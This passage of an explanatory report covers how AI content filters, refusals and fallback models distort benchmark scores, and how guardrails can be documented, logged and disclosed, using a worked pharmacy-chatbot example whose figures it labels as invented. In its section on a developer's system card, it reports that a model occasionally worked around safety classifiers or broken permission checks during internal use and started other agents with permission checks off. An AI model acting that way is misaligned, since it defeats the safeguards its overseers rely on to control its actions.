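They also conclude that Fable's main limitation in medicine is its "willingness to engage". Most of the evidence points instead to Anthropic's classifiers, which are outside the model. On RareBench, every refusal was a block that came before Fable had written anything. A hospital could avoid such blocks by turning on fallback or applying for vetted access, neither of which would change Fable's own willingness to answer. The study dates from July, before Anthropic loosened the biology classifier, so its refusal rates are probably out of date.

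The way a test scores refusals can determine whether a new model appears to be an improvement. *GlobeBench* (2026) tests whether models can simulate software, games and other environments in text. It counts refusals as failures, because a simulator that produces nothing is useless. By that measure, Fable 5 succeeded on about 7% of items and Fable 5.1 on about 22%. With refusals excluded, the scores were 36.84% and 36.62%. Nearly all of the improvement came from a fall in the refusal rate, from 80% to 41%. That fall helps people who need a simulator, but it isn't evidence that Fable 5.1 simulates better.

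Testing each configuration separately is the most informative approach. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026) reports separate results for Fable 5 alone, Opus 4.8 alone, and Fable with Opus as its fallback.

A safety test may need a different score from a capability test, because a blocked task is often a success in a safety test but a failure in a capability test. A developer who wants to know how dangerous a model's hacking skills are needs to score the model without its safeguards, since counting blocked tasks as failures would make a highly capable model look harmless. To find out whether the safeguards work, the developer has to test the whole product, including the fallback model, because its answers also reach the user.

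A study of the main model's own refusals has to separate them from the host's blocks. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) compares models' stated safety rules with what they do. When Microsoft's filter blocked a prompt before OpenAI's o4-mini could answer it, the researchers recorded a refusal but marked it as the filter's. Without the mark, the block would count as o4-mini following a rule it might have broken.

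### Studies that ran into a filter

Medical researchers met this problem years before Fable. For *MedAlign* (2023), clinicians wrote instructions for language models about patients' medical records. Microsoft's filter blocked 44 of the 303 instructions for at least one version of GPT-4. One phrase that set it off described a baby's trouble with breastfeeding. The researchers first counted each blocked instruction as a wrong answer, then compared all the models again on the remaining 259. The results hardly changed, but the researchers would not have known this if they had recorded only right and wrong answers.

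A low overall block rate can hide large gaps in parts of the data. *The Average Patient* (2026) tests whether language models playing psychiatric patients answer like real people. In its main questionnaire experiments, a cloud platform's self-harm filter blocked 75 of 27,785 prompts, or 0.27%. Nearly all the blocked prompts came from one group for a depression questionnaire, where five OpenAI models each lost 13 or 14 of 50. On an eating disorder questionnaire, the filter blocked up to about 20% of the more severe cases. In interviews, it removed 78.8% of Llama 3.3's answers to the question about suicidal thoughts. If the researchers had recorded the removed answers as "no", Llama's patients would have seemed much less suicidal than the model had portrayed them.

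Filters can also block text that seems harmless. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) describes a guessing game in which models received up to 1,024 encyclopedia summaries at once. Two Chinese hosts rejected some of the longest prompts, and their error messages did not identify the passage responsible. For one host, Moonshot, the researchers found the passages by repeatedly splitting the text and testing each part, which took 105 requests. Moonshot's filter let one prompt through twice and later blocked it ten times in a row, so the researchers accepted that a text passed only after it had passed three times in a row. A study that sent each prompt once could have reported some of this inconsistency as differences between models.

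The model that grades the answers may have filters too. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies the ways models refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 returned no usable judgement on 5 of 100 examples because of the provider's content controls. Four of these were among the 77 refusals the study was about. Filters on an automated grader can therefore remove the examples that matter most to a safety study, even if the model under test answers everything.

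Results can also depend on the software that runs a model as an agent. LatchBio ran its own biology benchmarks on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 in two such programs, Pi and Claude Code. On one benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. Opus 5 had more refusals in Claude Code than in Pi on every benchmark outside biosecurity. The reason is unclear, but the programs may send different text to the classifiers. Outside biosecurity, most refusals came after the model had started its analysis, and 40% of these involved opening a common type of biological data file. A test with the same questions but no files might have missed these refusals.

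Audits of consumer chatbots have the same difficulty, and auditors have less information to resolve it. NewsGuard tests whether chatbots repeat false claims. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* lists subscription tier, location, language, earlier conversation and changes to guardrails among the things that can affect a chatbot's answers, so NewsGuard treats each audit as a record of a particular time. An API test might not reproduce the results, even on the same day.

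### Reporting an evaluation

François Chollet of ARC Prize accepts that testers may use different settings for different providers, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported", according to The Decoder. A few studies already report filters clearly. *ClawArena-Team* (2026), a benchmark for models that direct other agents, states that it tested Fable 5 "as shipped", with automatic fallback to Opus 4.8. It reports 124 fallbacks, concentrated in one security scenario, so readers know which result to treat with caution.

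*EnigmaForge* (2026), a puzzle benchmark, reports filter blocks, connection failures and invalid answers in separate columns. A filter blocked 585 of Fable 5.1's 600 attempts, but the model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 that got through. The benchmark treats the model's overall result as a lower bound instead of ranking it as a zero.

Testers also need to name the unit they count. In June, Artificial Analysis reported fallback on about 8% of tasks. In September, it reported that fallback models had produced about 4% of Fable 5.1's output tokens. Readers cannot conclude from these figures that fallback halved, because a task counts as one fallback whether Opus wrote all of the answer or a small part of it.

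For the pharmacy chatbot, a short statement could cover all three meanings of a score. The figures here are invented:

> The chain tested its chatbot on 2 December 2026 through its public website, with the settings customers get. The host listed the main model's version as 3 November. The host's drug misuse filter and the chain's filter for treatment questions both had a threshold of 0.5 and replaced blocked messages with a stock reply. The chain used no fallback model, retries or streaming. Pharmacists graded the text after redaction. Of 400 ordinary questions, the drug misuse filter blocked 16, the treatment filter blocked 8 and the model declined 6. The chatbot answered the other 370, and 350 of those answers were correct. It scored 87.5% if blocks and refusals count as failures, and 94.6% if only the questions it answered count. When the chain set both filters to annotate messages instead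 of blocking them, the chatbot answered 22 of the 24 blocked questions correctly, so the main model with its system prompt scores 93.0%. The chain also asked 100 questions about a customer's own treatment, and counted a block or referral as a success. The treatment filter blocked 88, the model referred 9 to a pharmacist, and the chatbot answered 3.

The chatbot failed on 50 of the ordinary questions. The drug misuse filter caused 16 of those failures, and the chain can change that filter's threshold itself.

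## What should the record of a guardrail contain?

Before anyone at the pharmacy chain changes that threshold, they need to know who chose 0.5, what the filter is supposed to prevent and which test results would stop being valid. They could look this up in a guardrail record with these fields:

| Field | Question |
|---|---|
| Name and owner | Which guardrail is this, and who is responsible for it? |
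| Position | Does it check the user's message, a tool call or the draft answer? |
| Purpose and hazard | What harm is it there to prevent? |
| Policy version | Which written rules define a violation? |
| Mechanism and model version | Is it a word list, a classifier, a judge or a probe, and which release is running? |
| Threshold | At what score does it act? |
| Languages, media and surfaces | Which traffic can it check, and which goes unchecked? |
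| Default state and control | Is it on unless somebody turns it off, and who can do that? |
| Action and notice | What happens to flagged content, and who finds out? |
| Behaviour on failure | What happens if it crashes or takes too long? |
| Exemptions | Which users or tasks skip it, and until when? |
| Error rates | How much does it miss and wrongly block, on which examples, and when did someone measure this? |
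| Known gaps | What do staff already know it fails to catch? |
| Logging and retention | What evidence of each decision remains, and for how long? |
| Change history | What were the settings on a given day, and why did someone change them? |

The owner and purpose of a guardrail are harder to record than they look. The pharmacy's output filter has two owners, since the host maintains the classifier and the chain sets the threshold. If the record lists only the chain's web team, an employee who suspects a fault in the classifier won't know whom to call. The purpose has to identify a specific harm to prevent, such as answers that help a customer misuse codeine. Nobody can use an entry like "keeps the chatbot safe" to test the filter, or to decide later whether the chain could do without it.

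The default state matters most when a developer forgets a setting. On Amazon Bedrock, a request that names no guardrail gets none, according to AWS's documentation for *guardrailIdentifier*. A developer who names a guardrail but omits its version gets an error. A developer who omits the guardrail altogether, for example when adding a new page to the website, gets unfiltered answers and no error, unless the company's account enforces a guardrail on every request.

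Gaps in coverage can be just as hard to notice. OpenAI's moderation classifier sorts text and images into 13 categories, but 7 of them, including sexual content involving minors and hate, work only on text. If a developer sends only an image, the classifier returns a score of 0 for those 7, according to OpenAI's *Moderation*. Someone reading the log later could take the 0 as proof that the image was harmless, when the classifier had not checked it for those categories.

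OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) is close to a guardrail record for this classifier. It gives a dated model version, a definition of each category, the media each one covers and test results from September 2024. The result for each category is a single number between 0 and 1 that summarises precision and recall over all possible thresholds, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. These numbers show that the classifier is better at some categories than others. But the document contains no thresholds or false positive rates, so a developer can't work out how many harmless messages the classifier would flag. The document also reports better accuracy in forty languages without giving a figure for any of them.

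### Hazard-Aware System Cards and Policy Cards

Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose recording guardrails in a Hazard-Aware System Card, a document that covers the whole system. Before release, the developer uses red teaming, threat modelling and ethical reviews to list possible harms in a hazard log, then describes the "embedded guardrails" meant to reduce each one. Readers can therefore spot a hazard that has no guardrail, which they could not do from a list of filters alone. The developer also estimates how likely each hazard is for a given input. The card does not score the damage, because that depends on where and how people use the system.

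Each hazard gets an identifier such as ASH-2025-0023, made up of ASH for "AI Safety Hazard", the year of discovery and a running number. It is modelled on the CVE number, the standard way for security staff to refer to a particular software flaw. ASH numbers have no central system like the one for CVE numbers, so for now each company would issue its own. Sidhpurwala and colleagues concede that this could lead to overlapping numbers and confusion, but they think it is better than having no identifiers. Within one company, staff could use the numbers straight away to connect an incident to the guardrail that failed and to the repair.

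Software would write much of the card. When the developer builds and deploys a release, a program copies the guardrail versions and thresholds from the configuration files, checks the card against a fixed template, signs it and stores it with the release. The card also links to an inventory of the system's components, and the G7 has its own list of contents for such inventories. A company can set its deployment software to block a release if the card lacks a security contact, a hazard has no mitigation status or a guardrail has gone back to an earlier version.

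The paper gives a hypothetical example of how a repair changes the card. A health assistant had begun to give dangerous medical advice, and complaints and downvotes suddenly rose while version 1.2 of the card was current. The safety team judged the problem to be a new variant of a known hazard and numbered it ASH-2025-0142. After engineers changed the checking model's instructions and the system prompt, the company published version 1.3, dated 23 July 2025. In this version, the company added the hazard to the log, updated the description of the guardrail for medical queries, documented the new line in the system prompt and linked to an internal incident report.

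A hospital that read the entry for version 1.3 would learn what had changed and why, but not how well the repair worked. The entry describes the guardrails as "strengthened" but doesn't give recall before and after the change, or the number of harmless wellness questions that the stricter check now blocks. The entry for version 1.2 records that the model's parameters were changed for speed and that no safety components were affected. But a change to the main model can alter the answers that reach the output checks, so the error rates of those checks may have changed even though nobody touched them. The history also skips from version 1.0 to 1.2 without explanation. The example is only an illustration, and a real card could easily include the missing numbers.

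*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) starts from rules instead of harms. A Policy Card is a ten-section file that software can read while the system runs. Each rule specifies an actor, the action they are attempting, its target and a condition. The rule then allows the action, denies it or requires escalation, usually to a person.

In Mavračić's example card for a clinic's triage assistant, the assistant may suggest a patient's priority only if it has the patient's vital signs, the risk level is below 0.6, its confidence is at least 0.8 and there is no red-flag symptom. The case goes to clinical staff if there is a red flag, low confidence, a missing vital sign or chest pain in someone aged 65 or over. The assistant may never diagnose or prescribe. Exceptions need an approver, a justification and a time limit. At remote clinics, staff can override the rules for 12 hours if two people approve and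 staff supply a callback reference.

A separate program checks every card for mistakes. It rejects a card if its logs are kept for less time than the interval between reviews, since the evidence would disappear before anyone looked at it. It also compares the evidence the rules require with the list of what the system logs.

The main practical difference between the two proposals is that editing a Policy Card changes a live chatbot. A company can use a Hazard-Aware System Card to stop a release, but editing it after the release has no effect on the chatbot. If the pharmacy's software read its threshold from a Policy Card, the documented threshold would be the one the software used.

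However, a Policy Card has no section for hazards, though it can link to a risk assessment or a system card. A card can also measure the wrong thing. One of the triage card's two targets is for precision: clinicians should judge 90% of escalations to have been warranted. An assistant that escalated only the most obvious emergencies could meet this target while missing many others. The other target is for how quickly clinicians review a case, so neither would reveal poor recall.

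The effect of a Policy Card also depends on what applies it. Mavračić allows for a separate gateway that checks each action, and for AI agents that read and apply their own cards. A gateway is a guardrail, but a card that the main model applies to itself is more like a system prompt. A gateway also needs another component, such as a classifier, to detect the red-flag symptom. If that component misses the symptom, the gateway will apply the rule for a routine case.

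Mavračić provides example cards for a bank, a clinic and a military planner, all of which pass the checking program, but no results from a live deployment. Neither proposal includes evidence that companies that keep such files have fewer incidents.

### A record for the pharmacy's output filter

This is how the chain might describe its output filter on 2 December 2026, the day it tested the chatbot. The details are invented.

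| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and owner | OUT-01, version 7. The chain's digital services manager owns the settings, and the host owns the classifier |
| Position | Reads the draft answer and the customer's question, before redaction |
| Purpose and hazard | Stops answers that help someone misuse a medicine (hazard PH-03) |
| Policy version | The host's content rules of 1 September 2026 |
| Mechanism and model version | The host's safety classifier, release of 23 November 2026 |
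| Threshold | 0.5 for drug misuse |
| Languages, media and surfaces | English text on the public website |
| Default state and control | On. The manager can change it with a pharmacist's approval |
| Action and notice | Replaces the draft with a stock reply, which tells the customer that a check stopped the answer and gives the pharmacists' telephone number |
| Behaviour on failure | After 2 seconds, lets the draft through unchecked and logs a timeout |
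| Exemptions | None |
| Error rates | Recall 82% (82 of 100) and false positive rate 0.3% (3 of 900), on answers that pharmacists labelled on 25 November 2026 |
| Known gaps | Wrong doses, harmful combinations of medicines, and any language but English |
| Logging and retention | Scores, reason codes and redacted answers for 90 days, with a review every 14 days |
| Change history | Version 7, 25 November 2026: tested the host's new classifier and kept the threshold at 0.5 |

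The entry for known gaps is probably the most useful to a newcomer. A new manager might well assume from the name "output filter" that the filter would catch a wrong answer about Anna's tablets.

Now suppose that pharmacists reviewing a sample of answers find two that should not have gone out. Both helped with misuse, and the filter had scored them 0.43 and 0.47. On 4 December the chain lowers the threshold to 0.4. Changing the setting takes a few seconds, but several entries in the record are now wrong:

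| | Version 7 | Version 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Recall | 82% | 91% |
| False positive rate | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Mistaken blocks per month | about 600 | about 1,900 |
| Change history | New classifier tested | Threshold lowered after two misses in the pharmacists' review, with the name of the pharmacist who approved it |

If the chain saved the score of each of the 1,000 labelled answers, it can get the new error rates by counting how many scored at least 0.4, without running the classifier again. This does not work if the host has replaced the classifier since 25 November, because the saved scores would then come from a different model. The chain should leave the two answers that prompted the change out of the recall figure. It chose the new threshold partly to catch them, so counting them would make the filter look better than it is.

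The figures for mistaken blocks assume about 188,000 of the chatbot's 200,000 monthly questions get past the input checks, the same proportion as in the December test. If 1 draft in 1,000 helps with misuse, the lower threshold stops about 17 more bad answers a month and blocks about 1,250 more good ones, or 74 for each bad answer stopped. That seems acceptable when a mistaken block means a customer has to ring a pharmacist. The extra blocks would also add about 40 calls a day, so the manager should ask the pharmacists before lowering the threshold.

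The chain also has to repeat its test of the whole chatbot. The score of 87.5% on ordinary questions is for version 7, and version 8 will probably block two or three more of the 400. If some customers write in a dialect that the classifier scores too high, many of the new mistakes may affect them, so the chain should recount the mistakes for that group separately. It doesn't need to retest what happens on a timeout or recheck the list of languages, because the threshold doesn't affect either.

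### Connecting a record to one answer

A record covers everything a guardrail does. Finding out what happened to a single answer requires a log entry made at the time of the check, with the guardrail's identifier and version. The entry should also include a reason code from a fixed list, such as "below threshold", "timed out" or "exempt", so that staff can count the reasons without reading free text.

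One question can pass through several checks, so all the entries for it need a shared number. Engineers call the full set of entries for a request a trace, and each timed step in it a span. The pharmacy's trace for one answer might include this span for the output filter:

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Trace number | 48213 |
| Time | 3 December 2026, 14:02 |
| Guardrail | OUT-01, version 7 |
| Classifier release | 23 November 2026 |
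| Category and score | Drug misuse, 0.46 |
| Threshold | 0.5 |
| Decision and reason code | Passed, below threshold |

Amazon Bedrock can supply most of this. AWS's *AppliedGuardrailDetails* lists the guardrail's identifier and version, whether it belongs to the customer's account or another one, and whether it was specified in the request or enforced by the account or organisation. *GuardrailTraceAssessment* describes the rest of the trace, which can include the reason for any action, the results for the input and the output, and the text the model wrote. All these fields are optional, so the chain's software should not assume they will be present.

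A guardrail's version number on Bedrock identifies the customer's settings but not the state of the classifiers behind them, which AWS updates. AWS's *Deploy your guardrail* explains that a version is a snapshot of the settings, which the customer takes from a working draft when satisfied with it. An application can also run the draft itself, and then the log contains "DRAFT" instead of a number. Nobody can recover the settings from that entry, because someone may have edited the draft since.

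OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, automatically creates a span (a record of one operation) for each guardrail check. According to OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, the span shows whether the "tripwire" fired, meaning that the check found a reason to stop the agent. OpenAI's reference page *Guardrails* says that a check returns this yes-or-no result and an optional field for other information, so developers who want the score, threshold and version have to add them. A separate OpenAI library distinguishes a check that found a problem from one that failed to run, which is essential for a filter that fails open, meaning that it lets content through when the check fails to run.

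Developers can also ask OpenAI for moderation scores with each generated answer, one set for the input and one for the output. If the moderation check itself fails, the response can contain an error in place of the scores. OpenAI points out that a refusal that discusses harmful content can trigger a flag, so a flagged output in the log doesn't always mean the model gave a harmful answer.

These products use different names for the same things. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for traces, is meant to give monitoring tools a common vocabulary, but its conventions for generative AI are unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that they moved to their own repository in June 2026 and that on 21 August they still had the status "Development" and no official release. The conventions have included an attribute for the identifier of a Bedrock guardrail, which appears on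 libelektra's programming documentation page *AWS_BEDROCK_GUARDRAIL_ID*.

Companies have also added their own guardrail terms. An OpenTelemetry package from Microsoft creates a span for each guardrail check. Microsoft recommends placing this span inside the span of the step the guardrail protects, so that an engineer can see which model call or tool call the check belonged to. The span holds the decision and can include a reason. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding* requires each finding to have a risk category and a severity, and allows a score and the policy's identifier and version. The package leaves out the message text unless the developer opts in, which keeps personal data out of the trace by default. NVIDIA defines a different set of guardrail attributes for NeMo Guardrails, so a company that used both products would have to match up the names before comparing their logs.

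### Investigating a complaint

On 5 December, a customer complains that two days earlier the chatbot explained how to take more codeine than the packet allows. The chain's investigator types in the same question and gets the stock reply. The investigator could easily conclude that the customer is mistaken.

The log entry for 3 December, however, shows that the answer scored 0.46 under version 7 and passed, because the threshold was then 0.5. Version 8, which the investigator has just tried, blocks anything scoring 0.4 or higher. Without version numbers in the log, the investigator would not have known that the test used a different configuration from the customer's. Asking the question again is weak evidence in any case, because the model may draft a different answer.

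The log would have pointed to other causes if the entry had been different:

| What the investigator finds | Probable cause |
|---|---|
| No entry for the output filter | The request came through a page or app with no guardrail attached |
| "Timed out" | The filter failed open |
| "Exempt" | Somebody had excluded this user or task |
| A score above the threshold, but the action was to annotate | The filter worked, and the settings let the answer through |
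| A block, although the customer saw the text | The application ignored the block, or streamed the answer before the check had finished |

Each of these needs a different fix. A better classifier would not help with any of them, because the filter either never checked the answer or classified it correctly.

Next, the investigator needs to know how many other customers received such answers. Because the log contains scores, a search can find every answer that scored between 0.4 and 0.5 during the nine days of version 7. There should be about 380, of which perhaps 5 are bad, and a pharmacist could read them all in a day. If the log recorded only "passed" or "blocked", the pharmacist would have to read about 56,000. Answers from before 25 November need new scores first because an older classifier scored them.

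Amazon's GuardDuty, which looks for signs of attack, includes similar details in its reports of suspicious activity, called findings. AWS's *BedrockGuardrailDetails* lists up to ten guardrails for a finding, and whether they acted on the model's input or output. For day-to-day monitoring, AWS's *Troubleshooting and monitoring Amazon Bedrock Guardrails usage with Amazon CloudWatch* describes how to set an alarm on the number of times a guardrail intervenes. The pharmacy should set one for unusually low numbers as well as high ones. If a filter that normally blocks 60 answers a day blocks none, somebody has probably disconnected it.

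### Upkeep, drift and proof of effect

Keeping such records takes work, and Sidhpurwala and colleagues expect some engineering teams to see it as an obstacle to rapid innovation. They propose automating it. That works for facts already in a settings file, such as versions, thresholds, actions and timeouts, which make up about half of the fields. A person has to write the purpose, the known gaps and the reason for each change, but the purpose rarely changes, and a manager can record the reason for a new threshold in a minute.

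Labelled tests take much more effort, because pharmacists have to read and judge 1,000 answers. But the chain needs those tests to choose a sensible threshold, whether or not it keeps a record. The objection is stronger for a company with hundreds of filters. It could reasonably keep full records for filters against serious harm and write a few lines for a list of swear words. Sidhpurwala and colleagues similarly suggest that companies could add the optional parts of their card gradually, according to how risky the system is.

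An outdated record is sometimes worse than none, because people rely on it. Mavračić calls this problem "policy drift" and proposes version numbers and automatic checks. But the checking program for Policy Cards checks only whether a card is complete and consistent, so a card with a threshold of 0.5 passes even if the running filter uses 0.7. To catch that mismatch, the chain's software has to compare the record with the live settings, for example every night. This kind of drift would be prevented if the filter read its threshold directly from the card.

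Neither method detects a change by the host. OpenAI says it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and warns that rules based on its scores may need recalibration. Its example code requests "omni-moderation-latest", and the sample result contains the same name, so a developer who logs that name can't tell one upgrade from the next. The simplest way to detect a change is to send the same 50 saved answers to the filter every day and compare the scores. If the scores shift while the settings stay the same, the host has probably changed the classifier, and the error rates in the record need to be measured again.

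The most serious objection is that a company can fill in every field for a filter that does very little. An auditor who sees a name, an owner and a threshold knows only that someone has documented the filter. Mavračić proposes testing the rules. Testers feed made-up cases to a copy of the system that uses the same card, and check that each rule allows, denies or escalates as it should. Auditors can also replay logged events against the card. Both tests can show that the triage assistant escalates whenever the red-flag field is "true", but checking that the field is "true" whenever a patient has a red-flag symptom requires real cases that clinicians have labelled.

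For this reason, a buyer or auditor should first read the error rates, along with the test set used and the date of the test. Without these, the record describes only what the filter was intended to do.

A filter's error rates apply only where it is running, so the record should also include a monthly count of the exchanges each classifier checked on each surface. While Anthropic's biology classifiers were off on its contractor platforms, that count would have been zero out of about 12 million exchanges a month on those platforms.

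## What do developers publish about their filters, and what do they hold back?

The largest AI developers name their main filters and usually outline how they work. They publish error rates less often and rarely publish the thresholds they use. Businesses that build products on these developers' models often publish nothing about filters.

### Six developers compared

Anthropic and OpenAI publish a system card with each major model. In September, Anthropic published its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about a page on the safeguards that operate while people use the model, and a later chapter of about eight pages on how much hacking and weapons misuse they catch and how well they withstand jailbreaks.

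Google Cloud's documentation for customers, *Safety (Responsible AI)*, distinguishes filters that customers cannot change from content filters whose thresholds they set, and offers Gemini itself as an extra filter for difficult cases. Kramár and colleagues published miss rates for several probe designs, but their paper does not establish which design protects the Gemini app today, or at what threshold. In an update on its responsible AI work, Google (2026) mentions "conditional system instructions", presumably instructions that the model receives only in certain circumstances. An outside tester who doesn't know those circumstances can't tell which answers the instructions affected.

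xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use, loss of control and dangerous capabilities. In an earlier document, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company mentions input filters against abuse and a fixed reminder of its safety policy that it places before the customer's own text on the API. The reminder complicates comparisons. When Anthropic tests a model on its API without a system prompt, the model gets no instructions. A tester who sends Grok 4 Fast a bare question through xAI's API is testing the model with xAI's instructions attached.

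Meta offers its filter Llama Guard for anyone to download and test. It has also published a safety report on its Muse Spark model, which *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines along with seven other developer documents. We found no description of the filters for Muse Wonder, Meta's newer flagship model.

Among Chinese developers, Alibaba has published the most useful material, although it dates from 2025. Its Qwen team explained how it labelled the training examples for Qwen3Guard, a filter that anyone can download, and gave its scores on public tests. That is more than most developers reveal about any filter, but the team did not describe the configuration around Alibaba's own chatbot.

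| Developer | Names its filters | Explains how they work | Gives error rates | States which tests had filters on | Logs later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, for hacking | In charts, for hacking | Yes, with some inconsistencies | In the Fable 5 card and separate announcements |
| OpenAI | Yes | In outline | For its image filters | For most tests | Yes, in a dated log |
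| Google | Yes | In customer documentation and research papers | For probes, in a research paper | Not found | Not found |
| xAI | Input filters, in 2025 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Only a "last updated" date |
| Meta (Muse Wonder) | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Alibaba (Qwen3Guard) | Yes | In detail | F1 scores on public tests | Tests cover the filter alone | Not found |

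"Not found" means that a search in December 2026 turned up no statement on the point. The company may still have made one.

Some developers have published little even about what their models can do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) compared the tests that seven developers had published. For biology and chemistry, it counted more than ten tests for Claude Opus 4 and none for DeepSeek's R1. These tests covered the models rather than their filters, but outsiders need them to judge how good the filters must be.

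### The Fable 5.1 card

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is over 200 pages long. In the introduction, Anthropic promises that each section will state which configuration it used for testing. The sections mostly do, but the meaning of "safeguards" changes over the course of the card.

In the summary, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as the same model as Fable 5.1 with "more permissive safeguards" in biology and hacking. Ten pages later, it writes that Mythos 5.1 "has no safeguards", and on the same page it describes the helpful-only version in almost the same words. These descriptions fit three different configurations. The version of Mythos for vetted biologists keeps the hacking filters, the version in the hacking tests had its filters off but presumably kept its trained refusals, and the helpful-only version has neither. A reader who took "no safeguards" literally would wrongly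 conclude that Anthropic gives its vetted customers a model with no protection.

Anthropic also gives conflicting accounts of which version of the model it used for the biology tests. It first writes that it ran all of them on the final snapshot, meaning the finished model. Two pages later, it explains that several scores come from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, because refusals would have made the model look less capable than it is. Using the helpful-only version was sensible, since the tests were meant to measure dangerous knowledge, but the first statement should have mentioned the exception.

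The chapter on harmful requests, which matters most to ordinary customers, also has confusing labels. Anthropic explains that where it distinguishes the two names, "Fable 5.1" means the model on claude.ai and "Mythos 5.1" means the model on the API, but the main table lists both results under Fable 5.1. Because the production classifiers were off, the 99.53% harmless rate on claude.ai measures only the model and its prompt. The product probably does better with the classifiers on, but the table has no figure for it.

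Anthropic apparently ran some of these tests with the classifiers on. It says production safeguards made harmful technical help less frequent in the child safety tests and partly offset weaker results in long conversations, but it gives no numbers for either effect. OpenAI's results for ChatGPT Images 2.0 show how useful such numbers would be.

In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time on the API and 94% of the time on claude.ai. Before launch, Anthropic added wording to the claude.ai system prompt to stop the model from describing self-harm as an effective way of coping. Anthropic reports that this partly worked, but doesn't say whether it measured the 94% before or after the change.

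Anthropic writes in the Fable 5.1 card that the model has the same biological safeguards it deployed with Fable 5. But Anthropic had replaced Fable 5's first biology classifier with one that blocked far less, and readers can't tell from the card alone which one Fable 5.1 has. Anthropic's other announcements that month suggest it is the newer one. A version number in the card would also clear this up.

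The error rates of the hacking classifiers are hard to use for a different reason. Anthropic shows recall and block rates in charts, and the accompanying text gives comparisons such as "significantly fewer" but no percentages or number of examples. The hacking categories in the charts come from a separate framework document, and the fullest account of Anthropic's protections is in its August risk report. A security manager may need all three documents to understand one bar in a chart.

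Most of these faults could each be fixed with one sentence, and none of them changes Anthropic's overall conclusions about risk. Anthropic is also frank in the card about unwelcome results, such as that during internal use the model occasionally worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a task. These cases, together with rarer ones in which the model started other agents with permission checks off, made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses.

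Anthropic changed its automated attack test after the previous card, removing two tasks, adding seven and using a newer model to catch cheating. It listed these changes and reran the revised test on three older models, so readers can compare Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 on the same version of the test.

### What OpenAI includes in its cards

OpenAI states that it ran the main safety tests on GPT-6 Astra without system-level safeguards, to check how the model itself behaves. It also ran its jailbreak tests without the production classifiers, and warns that these tests therefore measure only one layer of protection.

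The tests for users under 18 are less clear. OpenAI ran them "with U18 protections in place", but it uses similar language for both the model's training and restrictions in the product. If the product restrictions were on, the scores for teenagers and adults measure different things.

The card opens with a dated change log, which had six entries by the end of September. One corrects health test results that OpenAI had published 19 days earlier, because it had run the test with a wrong setting. The others add products, clarify wording or update tests. None of the six records a change to a filter. Readers can't tell whether the filters stayed the same or the log doesn't cover them. OpenAI could make this clear by adding a line on what the log covers.

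For biology, OpenAI gives scores for the model's own refusals and discusses its monitors separately. Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most dangerous prompts and 97.0% of the dual-use ones, and it avoided refusing 97.8% of harmless ones. OpenAI says it trained the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so the two layers would be less likely to make the same mistakes.

That is a sound idea, but to check whether it worked, an outsider needs the monitor's miss rate on the 3% of dual-use prompts that the model got wrong. The miss rate could be low across all prompts but much higher on those.

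### Surveys of disclosure

The broadest survey is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team from Stanford and other universities published for the third time in December 2025. The team scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, ranging from training data sources to usage monitoring. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though some of the fall may reflect new indicators and newly included companies, such as xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Most of the indicators don't concern filters, so a high total is weak evidence that a company documents its filters well.

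The 2025 AI Agent Index is closer to the subject because it covers finished products. Its researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents, using public documents and correspondence with the developers. They found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no testing by outsiders for 23. Most of the agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The developers of those models do publish safety results, so evidently much of the information published about models is not published about the products built on them.

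*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* traces the reasoning in eight documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. By its standard, an outside reader should be able to get from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the protection that supports the claim and the risk that remains. It concludes that even a candid, detailed document can give readers a summary of the company's judgement that they can only partly trace. The Fable 5.1 card fits this description. Anthropic argues carefully that its biology protections keep the risk low, but a reader can't follow the argument from the card alone.

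How much a company publishes can also vary from one release to the next. In April 2025, Fortune reported criticism of Google's short model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and noted that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short. Google promised a fuller report once per model family. Kevin Bankson, an expert on AI governance, worried that versions adapted for coding or cybersecurity might then go without published tests of their own, even though they can behave very differently. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because the company did not consider it a frontier model. A company could likewise change its filters for a minor release that gets no report.

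### Businesses that build on other companies' models

The pharmacy chain is in the same position as most of the companies in the AI Agent Index. The developer's system card and the host's manual don't cover the chain's own settings, so Anna can't learn from any public document that the chatbot's output filter doesn't check for wrong doses.

Red Hat's card for its customer chatbot and Cursor's page on its hacking filters show that a business can publish more without revealing anything about the internals of another company's model.

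The chain could publish something similar on a single web page, since its guardrail record already contains the necessary facts. The list of known gaps would be the most useful part to Anna, but the chain would probably be most reluctant to include it.

### The argument over secrecy

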